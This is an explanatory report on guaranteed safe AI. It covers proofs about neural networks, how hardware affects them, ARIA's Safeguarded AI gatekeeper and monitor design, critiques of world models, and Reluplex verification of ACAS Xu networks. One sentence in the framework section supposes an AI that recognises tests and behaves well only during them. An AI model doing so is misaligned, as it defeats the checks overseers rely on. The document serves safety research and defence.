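# Guaranteed safe AI and its dependence on computing hardware

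## What a safety proof covers and where hardware enters it

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that try to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. A guarantee is a proof that some stated kind of bad behaviour cannot occur, or a proven limit on how often it can. The usual alternative is testing, which means running a system on many inputs and looking for bad behaviour. The approaches generally combine a world model (a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings), a safety specification (a mathematical statement of which effects or outputs are acceptable) and a verifier (a program that tries to prove that the system meets the specification).

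Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are functions made of very many simple numerical steps, with constants that come from training on data rather than from a programmer. People can prove things about a function because it is a mathematical object, but to steer a car or answer a question it must run on a machine, which has a temperature, a power supply and manufacturing flaws. How much of a proof about the function carries over to the machine, and does the answer change if the machine is of an unfamiliar kind, such as a chip that computes with currents or quantum states?

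### One neuron and its proof

"Safe" is too broad a term to prove unless it is first turned into a property, a statement about the system that is either true or false and that a formula can express. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, collects meanings that range from "bad things do not happen" to a car never exceeding the speed limit, which is easier to turn into a property. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual property for a neural network requires that whenever the inputs satisfy one condition, the outputs satisfy another. In one of its examples, a network for aircraft collision avoidance must not advise "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

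A single artificial neuron makes a smaller example. Suppose it controls the brakes of a warehouse cart by computing the score s = 2a − b + 0.1, and the cart brakes when s is above 0. Input a is the strength of a radar echo and input b is a camera's estimate of how clear the floor ahead is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The engineers want the cart to brake on a fairly strong echo even when the camera detects no obstacle, so the property to prove is that s stays above 0 for every a from 0.5 to 0.6 and every b from 0.9 to 1.0.

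The score rises with a and falls as b grows, so its lowest value is at the smallest a and the largest b. There it equals 2 × 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 0.1, which is above 0, and every other permitted pair scores higher. Testing a thousand pairs would take more work and, even if every score were positive, would leave infinitely many pairs unchecked.

A verifier does this for networks with thousands of neurons or more, whose functions are nonlinear, so the worst case cannot be found by inspection. It may answer "true", "false" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard criteria: a verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true, given enough time. Neither implies the other, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound but not complete, and one that always answers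 "true" is complete but not sound. Szász and colleagues point out that a search for bad inputs that reports "true" when it finds none is also complete, provided it searches on the network that actually runs, because it will find no bad inputs if none exist. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) uses "complete" slightly differently, for an algorithm that delivers either a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Soundness matters more for safety, because an incomplete verifier wastes effort on questions it cannot settle, while an unsound one can approve a cart that does not brake.

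Verifiers are themselves large programs tuned for speed, and they have bugs. A certificate reduces the need to trust them. It is a compact object, such as a proof or a bound, that someone can check more easily than find. For the neuron, this identity will do:

s = 0.1 + 2(a − 0.5) + (1.0 − b)

Multiplying out the brackets gives back the original formula, and neither bracket can be negative on the permitted ranges, so s is at least 0.1. Checking this doesn't require knowing how the identity was found. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a small program can likewise check a verifier's certificate, and then only that program has to be correct. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework on this principle inside Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. Outside verifiers can propose any bounds, but a bound counts only once Lean has checked it.

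### What the proof is about

The proof about the neuron leaves out the radar, the chip and the cart. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued from the same kind of gap, in programs generally, that program verification is impossible in principle. As Paulson (2025) retells the argument in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, so a proof about the abstract program cannot guarantee anything about the program as it runs, and to think otherwise is to confuse two kinds of knowledge. Paulson, a computer scientist, is baffled that a trained logician could argue this. Haehnle answers the argument by using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that creates signals on a device.

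Fetzer's premise is hard to deny, and Murray and van Oorschot (2018) accept it in *BP*, a paper on what proofs contribute to computer security. They write that a proof is a deduction about a formal model, whereas a claim that a real system is secure rests on observation, so proof alone can never establish it. Fetzer's conclusion of impossibility does not follow, however, because a proof can be combined with other evidence. The claim that the cart will brake can rest on two premises, that the model has the property and that the machine matches the model in every respect on which the property depends. Proof establishes the first, while measurement, engineering and experience have to support the second. Murray and van Oorschot cite an earlier remark that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. That seems about right, and the question for hardware is then how well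 anyone can support the match for a given kind of machine.

By the late 1980s, it was clear that people easily overstate how closely a verified model matches the physical chip. *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* discusses the proofs Cohn had carried out on Viper, a microprocessor that a British defence laboratory had designed for safety-critical uses and that was then on sale as a verified chip. Cohn argues that verification always compares one model with another, because a device can only be observed and measured, and the designers' intention is in their heads. The word "verified" therefore needs to come with the level of description it applies to. One finished Viper proof showed that two descriptions of the processor agreed, but both represented the arithmetic unit with the same unexpanded expression, so the proof would have succeeded even if the chip added incorrectly.

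A proof's trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for the proof to hold in practice. *What the Proofs Assume* is an unusually candid list of the trusted base for seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's memory and processor). seL4's developers have a machine-checked proof that reaches down to the kernel's C code. They still assume that about 340 lines of handwritten assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and that some 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a proper initial state. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that it runs within its operating conditions. If a cosmic ray changes a value in memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. The developers must also trust the program that checks the proof, though they worry about it much less. They do not regard the list as a weakness, since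 it spares a sceptic from reading thousands of lines, but they add that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain.

### From the device to the world

Several steps connect the physics of a chip to a cart that stops in time. Physical devices hold and change states, the states represent numbers in some format, and a program operates on those numbers. The program should compute the network's function, whose output controls a system in its surroundings. A proof usually covers one or two of these steps and assumes the rest.

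The lowest-level assumptions are so ordinary that people forget to write them down. Software proofs commonly assume that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it. Row-hammer attacks violate this assumption by accessing one row of cells so rapidly that neighbouring rows lose their contents. Murray and van Oorschot point out that such an attack leaves a proof about a verified system formally intact, because the theorem concerned a model in which the attack cannot happen.

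The neuron's constant 0.1 has no exact binary form, so a digital chip that uses a binary number format stores a nearby value instead, and later operations may round again.

The program also involves choices, such as the order in which it combines 2a, −b and 0.1. The verifier usually checks an exported copy, normally in an exchange format called ONNX, rather than the program that runs. Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications in the field apply a result about the copy to the original without saying so. The format can be misunderstood. The ONNX documentation they consulted in 2024 explained convolution, a basic operation of image-recognition networks, in one sentence with no proper mathematical definition. George and colleagues describe the danger as proving a property of one object while the deployed system executes another.

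The worst-corner proof is about the function itself, s = 2a − b + 0.1, evaluated on exact real numbers. Szász and colleagues call this the theoretical network and distinguish it from the deployed network, the network as a particular machine and its software compute it.

Cordeiro and colleagues divide the argument connecting the function to the rest of the cart into three lemmas, each of which needs its own support. The network lemma, that the score s stays above 0 on the stated ranges, is already proved. The second must connect those ranges to real obstacles by showing that a pallet in the cart's path produces an echo between 0.5 and 0.6 and a camera reading between 0.9 and 1.0 once the sensor software has scaled them. The third must show that a decision to brake stops the cart before it hits the pallet, given its speed, its load and the floor. This is the role of a world model. If dust on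 the radar lowers the echo to 0.4 while the camera reads 1.0, s is −0.1 and the cart keeps moving, even though the proof about the neuron is correct.

### Four kinds of machine

A hardware paradigm is the physical way a machine computes. Conventional digital hardware represents everything as bits and computes with numbers of a fixed length. It includes ordinary processors and graphics processors (GPUs, which carry out thousands of arithmetic operations in parallel). Its circuits hold each bit in one of two clearly separated states and restore it to a clean 0 or 1, so small electrical disturbances normally do no harm. Cordeiro and colleagues note that nearly all neural networks run on digital hardware, and they treat analog machines as experimental.

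Neuromorphic hardware has a layout based on nervous systems. Many small units, each with memory close by, exchange brief all-or-nothing signals called spikes. Each unit adds up the spikes it receives, fires when the total crosses a threshold, and then resets. The number or timing of the spikes encodes the information. Some neuromorphic chips use digital circuits and others use analog ones, so the term describes how a machine organises computation more than what it is made of.

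Analog hardware represents a number with a continuous physical quantity. In one common design, a voltage represents an input and the conductance of a memory element represents a weight. By Ohm's law, the current through the element is the product of the two. Currents that meet in a wire add up without an adding circuit, so the neuron's score would be a current. Nothing restores an analog value to a clean state, so noise, temperature and small differences between devices directly affect the result.

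Quantum hardware computes with qubits, physical systems whose joint state assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to every possible string of bits. Operations transform the amplitudes, and a measurement returns one string at random, with a probability equal to the squared magnitude of its amplitude. Even a perfect quantum computer generally gives random answers, so the user has to repeat the run and count the results to estimate a probability. Current machines also disturb the amplitudes during the computation.

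Changing the hardware a network runs on is different from changing its architecture, which is the design of its computation. Examples of architectures are the feed-forward network, in which values pass through the layers once, and the transformer, the design behind current language models. TorchLean stores a network as a graph of operations and can interpret the same graph over exact real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so the arithmetic changes while the architecture stays the same. Moving a network from one GPU to another likewise changes the hardware but not the architecture.

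The function and the hardware are harder to separate on spiking and quantum machines. To put the neuron on a spiking chip, an engineer would ordinarily replace its formula with a unit that fires over time. A quantum classifier is a sequence of operations on qubits and does not contain the usual weighted sum. In both cases the function changes along with the chip, and a proof may fail to carry over because of either change.

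### Three ways hardware can matter

Hardware can change what the system computes. Szász and colleagues write the theoretical network as f(x; θ), for input x and parameters θ, and the deployed network as r(x; θ, E), where E is the whole environment: number format, hardware, software optimisations, order of operations and any randomness. If E is random, r(x; θ, E) is the set of all outputs with nonzero probability, and a proof about the deployed network has to cover all of them. Outputs can vary even on standard equipment. *TAO* (2025) notes that one network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or on repeated runs of the same GPU, because parallel threads may finish in a different order.

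If the machine's score never differs from the exact score by more than some δ on the stated ranges, the deployed neuron is safe whenever δ is below 0.1, the lowest exact score. The worst-corner proof then applies to a real machine, provided somebody can establish δ. For a digital chip with a known number format and order of operations, δ can be calculated. If an analog circuit's noise has no upper limit, no such δ exists, and the best available guarantee is statistical, meaning a bound that holds with a stated probability.

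Hardware also belongs to the trusted base, because a proof about a chip's behavior assumes that the chip matches its description. A proof can account for a rounding rule that makes a chip compute something other than the exact score, but it doesn't cover a defective chip that breaks the rule. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge's *Modelling Hardware* give two reasons why a formal proof cannot guarantee that actual chips work: models of the design are not always accurate, and fabrication can introduce defects. The computer that runs the verifier is in the trusted base too, unless a checker on another machine repeats the steps on which the result depends.

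Finally, hardware sets how fast verification runs. Proving properties of even simple networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take time exponential in the size of the network in the worst case. Many verifiers split a hard question into easier ones and bound each separately, and Szász and colleagues report that some do this partly or wholly on GPUs. Slower hardware doesn't change whether a theorem is true, but it may delay the proof until after it is needed, so speed decides in practice which networks get proofs. Certificates allow fast hardware to be used without being trusted. TorchLean can let a GPU search for a bound, but the bound becomes a verified claim only after the Lean checker has replayed it.

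## The guaranteed safe AI framework and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The proof about the cart's neuron needed two further arguments, one linking real pallets to sensor readings and one linking the decision to brake to a cart that stops. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper published in May 2024 by Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, made such arguments part of the guarantee and gave the family of approaches its name. Four of the seventeen, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, trace the paper to the Bletchley summit on AI safety, where they learned how similar their separate agendas were.

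Dalrymple and colleagues start from the problem that an AI system can pass its tests and still fail in use. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and then the figure no longer applies. A system that could recognise a test might also behave well only during tests. The framework still relies on assumptions about the world, but Dalrymple and colleagues want engineers to write them down as a mathematical model, so that a regulator can dispute them and a proof can use them.

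### Three components and their grades

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" says the specification should encode the level of risk that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

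World models run from level 0 to level 5. Level 0 has no world model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can interpret. At level 2, machine learning generates probabilistic causal models, and people can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists already have. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal models. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the fundamental laws of physics. Level 5 needs no world model because the specification holds in every possible world. One system can mix levels, with stronger models of its own sensors than of the people around it.

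A world model can express some uncertainty as probabilities, for instance how often pallets block an aisle. Where nobody has a basis for probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, the model can list the possibilities, and the proof must hold for each. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human behaviour, since an accurate and readable model of a person may be impossible. But if the model allows a warehouse worker to step in front of the cart at any moment, no verifier can prove that the cart never hits anyone unless the cart barely moves.

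Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which completely encodes everything humans might want in every context. Level 1 relies on the intuitions of human judges, and level 2 on rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as "the cart does not hit a pallet". Level 4 consists of logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts, level 5 of specifications that AI composes from parts that people have audited, and level 6 of hand-written specifications for comprehensive safety. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder to write than the cart's rule, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler stand-in for harm is subject to Goodhart's law, which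 holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one when somebody optimises for it.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates verifiers on a scale that goes up to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from improvised checks to an automated search that watches the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the method would cover every possible input if it ran forever. A level 8 method also states, after a finite time, how much it has left uncovered. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which includes a proof that the probability is zero. Level 10 adds that people can read and check the proof. The paper considers level 9 enough for formal proofs, since a proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines. It says that strong guarantees require level 8 or above, but its definition also accepts guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. Those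 don't help a system that must act in real time, such as a cart approaching a pallet.

### A bound relative to a world model

Suppose the warehouse's owners accept at most a 2% chance of hitting a pallet in a shift of 500 trips. In their world model, a pallet stands in the path on at most one trip in 50. When one does, the probability that the sensor readings fall outside the ranges in the neuron's property is at most 0.0005. When the cart brakes, the probability that it fails to stop in time is also at most 0.0005. To be cautious, the verifier counts every reading outside the ranges as a collision.

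Inside the ranges the score s is always at least 0.1, so the cart always brakes and the neuron adds nothing to the risk. The chance of a collision on one trip is at most 0.02 × (0.0005 + 0.0005) = 0.00002. The chance of at least one collision over 500 trips is at most 500 × 0.00002 = 0.01, or 1%, because it can't exceed the sum of the chances for each trip. The system meets its specification with a margin, and the verifier's result is at level 9.

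The 1% is relative to the world model, meaning that it follows from those three numbers. If forklift drivers start leaving pallets in the path on one trip in ten, the theorem remains true, but the real risk may be as high as 5%.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a simple way to allow for errors in the model itself. If a policy provably satisfies a specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The cart's specification already tolerates a 1% risk, and the possible model error adds to it. With ε = 0.00001 and 500 trips, the model is wrong somewhere with a probability of about 0.5%, and the total of 1.5% is still acceptable. With ε = 0.0001, the model error alone contributes 4.9%, so even a perfect verifier could not bring the total under 2%. Nobody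 can prove a value for ε, however. It has to come from observation, which still requires assuming that tomorrow will resemble the test period, although the calculation now includes that assumption explicitly.

The same sum can include errors made by the chip. Let η be the probability that, on a trip with a pallet, the chip gets the score wrong by 0.1 or more, an error large enough to keep the cart from braking. This adds at most 500 × 0.02 × η, or 10η. For η = 0.00001, that is 0.01 percentage points, much less than the model error. A noisy analog circuit with η = 0.001 would add one percentage point, raising the total from 1.5% to 2.5%, which is over the limit.

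### Checking the network or checking its proposals

The framework does not depend on how developers produced the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI, as long as the verifier and the world model can establish that the AI, or its output, satisfies the specification. The role of hardware differs greatly depending on whether the proof concerns the AI or only its output.

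The 1% bound depended on the neuron, and therefore on a machine that computes s accurately enough. Suppose instead that a large network proposes a speed several times a second, and a small program checks each proposal before the motors receive it. The program reads the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner and computes the stopping distance v²/(2d), for speed v and deceleration d, ignoring reaction time. With d = 2 metres per second squared and an obstacle 1 metre ahead, a proposal of 1.5 metres per second needs 0.56 metres to stop and passes. A proposal of 2.5 metres per second needs 1.56 metres, so the program rejects it and brakes.

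The rule does not refer to the network, so it works equally well if the network runs on a spiking chip or gives a different answer each time. The scanner, the checking program and its processor do have to work, and the brakes have to deliver the deceleration that the world model assumes. If a wet floor halves that deceleration, a cart moving at the accepted speed of 1.5 metres per second needs 1.13 metres to stop and hits the obstacle.

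A check of this kind is the core of the gatekeeper, a specialised AI. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, began its Safeguarded AI programme with this design. In ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), people build the gatekeeper with help from frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), the gatekeeper's task is to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, so that they stay within agreed guardrails for one application, such as balancing an electricity grid.

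Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, describes an automated control system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The certificate covers the behaviour of all three together. Dalrymple and colleagues explain that a backup is necessary because, if the monitor finds signs that the world model is inaccurate, switching the AI off may be dangerous, as it would be in a moving car. The backup has to bring the system to a safe state. They also suggest deploying an AI for a limited period and renewing its verification at the end. For the cart with ε = 0.0001, shortening the horizon from 500 trips to 50 cuts the chance of model error from 4.9% to 0.5%. This reduces the risk over a whole shift only if each renewal actually rechecks the world model.

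| Part | What it refers to | Does it refer to the main AI's internals? |
|---|---|---|
| World model and specification | Actions and their effects | No |
| Check on each proposal | The proposal and the world model | No |
| Advance certificate for the main controller | The function that the controller computes | Yes, if the controller is a neural network |
| Runtime monitor | Observations, compared with the world model | No |
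| Backup controller | Its own, usually simpler, program | No |

A certificate issued in advance therefore requires a mathematical description of the network. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists neural network controllers among the things its researchers must be able to express in the programme's new formal languages. Ammann considers this more of a practical problem than a conceptual one, because a neural network is a continuous function and the mathematics she has in mind can already describe such functions. The theoretical network is continuous, but a deployed one may round its values, compute with spikes or produce random outputs. The languages may well be able to express such behaviour, since Ammann also wants them to handle discrete and stochastic systems, but somebody would still have to write the description and show that it fits the device.

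Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest replacing the neural networks in a deployed system, or their key modules, with conventional programs that AI writes or that interpretability tools distil from a trained network. An ordinary processor could run such a program even if the original network ran on an exotic machine. A related approach, extracting a readable policy from a black-box system and proving it safe without a separate world model, falls outside their framework. They think it may be harder, because a policy can be more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than any policy for playing chess well. They leave open which approach is easier in a given domain.

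The paper discusses hardware mostly in terms of security. To counter attacks like row-hammer, it proposes an approach from earlier work by Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, which builds up from simple sensors, memories and processors with physics-based proofs. The main text does not discuss neuromorphic, analog or quantum machines.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million, with Dalrymple as director. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (11 April 2024) reported that the agency compared the guarantees it wanted with safety standards in nuclear power and passenger aviation, and that it intended to demonstrate a scalable proof of concept in one domain. According to Ammann, the original thesis also had a political aim, which was for successful demonstrations to build a consensus that developers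 should deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers.

The programme had three technical areas: scaffolding (the languages and tools), machine learning, and applications. For machine learning, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation to develop the capabilities that the gatekeeper workflow needed. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals.

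No organisation received the £18 million. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected by then. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive without that funding. When he told colleagues that he would probably select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked whether they could just stop, and they did. The scaffolding work, which had concentrated on control of physical systems, widened to include software and hardware verification. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

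ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications area, which would have funded AI for physical systems such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (AI with both beneficial and dangerous uses) might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if people can use the same model without it. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, succeeded him.

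Her thesis confirms that the £18 million went to tooling. It adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme no longer has a machine-learning area, and work is due to end in late 2027. These reasons concern the pace of AI and the prospects for agreement, so they are not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically. ARIA also cancelled the general workflow before anyone could have shown that it succeeds.

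Hardware has become one of the things to verify. Ammann's list of possible applications includes processors and their internal designs, cache coherence, whether a chip conforms to its instruction set, and firmware checked against models of the hardware, all of which belong to conventional digital computing. She also wants to move from pure software to systems whose behaviour depends on microelectronics, which would extend the proofs to part of the hardware.

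One of Ammann's open questions is how well alignment methods, the techniques for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, will generalise across large advances in capability or "paradigm changes". She does not say which paradigms she means, and her concern is the reliability of the AI agents that help to write models, specifications and proofs. A hardware change that made those agents less reliable would not let a false proof past a sound checker, but it could still lead to a misleading world model or a specification with a loophole, which no checker catches. She expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as proof search scales up.

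The programme has since gone further in the same direction with a funding call, which closed on 1 July 2026, for teams to build verified security-critical components and teams to attack them. According to a later version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites further "Blue Teams" on a rolling basis to build production-grade components with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a central partner tries to break the results. The precedent is HACMS, an American defence programme whose verified software withstood sustained attack. Safeguarded AI has also moved from ARIA's "Mathematics for Safe AI" area to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

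### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Even a successful gatekeeper depends on its world model, and critics think this is where the framework fails. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because somebody must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly which threats to worry about.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs work on symbol systems, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The guarantee did not cover the landing, or even a short circuit or defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars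 missions have failed, and one analysis he cites assigns roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

The threats that matter most are harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting precisely what a new virus will do to a person would require simulating the virus and a whole body for years. A leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life, with 2 billion atoms, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also require data on the body's initial state, and mapping a millionth of one human brain took 1.4 petabytes of data.

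The comparison is partly unfair, because one of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposals is for DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and checking a sequence against a list of known pathogens does not require simulating a body. But they also imagine an AI that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal.

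Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general complaint. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, as ε does for the cart, and that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because such an AI might have a model that no human can read or audit, and they concede that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. The AI might also need to predict only the few things its plan depends on, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything that could go wrong.

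Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replied to Dickson. He agreed with most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion, because he wants engineers to design systems that they can verify, rather than to verify arbitrary ones. He observed that the world has some five million bridges and that failures are rare enough to make the news. Bridge engineers rely on rules, equations and tables of material properties, and they know the conditions under which these apply. If the rules were written in a proof assistant such as Lean, an AI-designed bridge could come with a machine-checked proof that it follows them.

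That answers the demand for complete simulation. It also supports a good deal of Dickson's argument, because the theorem proves that the design follows the rules, while confidence that bridges built by those rules stay up comes from experience. There is no comparable record for novel pathogens or persuasive chatbots.

Omohundro also pointed out that a proof can cover an unlimited future without simulating it. For a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, the energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² never changes, where v is the weight's speed and x its distance from its rest position. Neither term can be negative, so ½kx² cannot exceed E, and x cannot exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight swings. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such simplifications exist for the cognition of neural networks. Omohundro accepted that the behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict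 in detail, but said that people could still constrain it by having infrastructure refuse any request from an AI without a proof that the request obeys the rules.

If Dickson is right that the world model is the bottleneck, a new kind of chip matters less than it first appears. In the cart's calculation, a chip that added 0.01% to the risk made no practical difference when the model error was 4.9%. But he also raises an objection about hardware, asking how anyone can know that a valid proof about a machine describes the one in front of them, down to the transistors and wires, with no backdoors or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the machine at all. The problem is harder for analog chips, because each copy may need its own description.

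Omohundro gives hardware a larger role. He sees provable protections for AI hardware as a way to control how much computing AI systems can use and whether they can copy themselves. He also relies on mature design rules to make physical systems predictable. Conventional digital chips have such rules, and by his reasoning a neuromorphic or analog machine would need comparable ones before a proof could rely on its behavior.

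Dickson is pessimistic only about the near term. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* and argues that attempts to specify correct behaviour through software, data and rules face fundamental limits, including some from physical engineering.

### The methods and today's frontier systems

The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes methods for the quantitative verification of safety as neither common nor practical for frontier AI systems at present. It says that nobody can use these techniques with current models and methods to give strong assurances about how a frontier system will behave. It also cites Dalrymple and colleagues and says that continued work may make quantitative assurances practical.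 Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, who co-wrote the framework paper, sit on the Consensus's steering committee, so its assessment is unlikely to reflect hostility to the approach.

They also say formal proof could help show that the code an AI writes, the software around it or the measures that contain it have particular safety properties. These proofs don't require a theorem about the frontier model itself, so they don't require an account of the chip the model runs on.

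Elsewhere they discuss a guardrail called Scientist AI, which takes no actions of its own. It would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action violates any plausible reading of the safety specification, and reject the action if that probability was too high. Some versions could come with quantitative bounds on their errors. If the guardrail is a large neural network, however, those bounds have to hold on the machine that runs it.

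## Proofs about a network as a mathematical function

An advance guarantee needs a theorem about the network itself, whether the network steers the cart or serves as a guardrail that checks another AI's proposals. The theorem was easy to prove for the cart's neuron because its score is linear. Larger networks apply a nonlinear function, called an activation function, after each neuron. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so relu(z) = max(0, z).

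### Collision avoidance and the Reluplex solver

The field's standard test case comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises them to turn left, turn right or carry on. An early design looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics, so its developers explored neural networks as a replacement. An array of 45 small networks could do the same job in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and passes them through six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. It returns a score for each of five pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

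Testers had already run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of the networks instead. Dedicated verification tools of the time could handle only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

The solver Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. If it proves that none exists, the property holds. Without the ReLUs, this problem could be solved with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Each ReLU adds a choice, because its input is either positive (the neuron is active) or negative (inactive). Fixing the choice for every neuron makes the problem linear again, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

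Reluplex avoids most of these choices by temporarily allowing a ReLU's output not to match its input. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two neurons, y = relu(x) + relu(−x), and ask whether some x from 0 to 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The solver starts with every value at 0. Since y is too small, it sets y to 0.5, which forces the first neuron's output up to 0.5. That neuron's input is still 0, so the solver raises the input, which is x, to 0.5 as well. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5, and its output stays at 0. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found a valid x without trying both cases for either neuron. It tries both cases only after repairing the same neuron five times. On the ACAS Xu networks, trying both cases for about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

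In a test of eight simple problems about two of the networks, Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. Of five general-purpose solvers tested on the same problems, the best solved three within a four-hour limit, and two solved none.

The main experiment covered ten properties. Two of them forbid "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, and Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it tried, in about 8 hours for one property and 3.5 for the other. Reluplex took nearly 110 hours to prove a property about distant, much slower aircraft for 41 networks, and ran out of time on the remaining four. It also ran out of time on another property.

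One property that failed was stricter than the engineers needed. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks, but this behaviour turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

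Katz and colleagues also proved that the verification problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as solving a large family of well-known problems. These include satisfiability, which asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes every clause in a formula true.

A network can encode such a puzzle. For the clause "A or B or not C", let the inputs a, b and c range from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for true. The neuron relu(c − a − b) gives 1 if C is true while A and B are false, which is the only assignment that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other assignment. A few more neurons rule out in-between inputs, since x − relu(2x − 1) is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether some input makes all these values zero would therefore solve every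 satisfiability puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. The annual verification competition includes 100 networks that encode satisfiability puzzles with up to 100 variables, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four tools solved all of them. If P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no tool can be fast on every network, but many useful cases are still within reach.

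### Bounding and splitting

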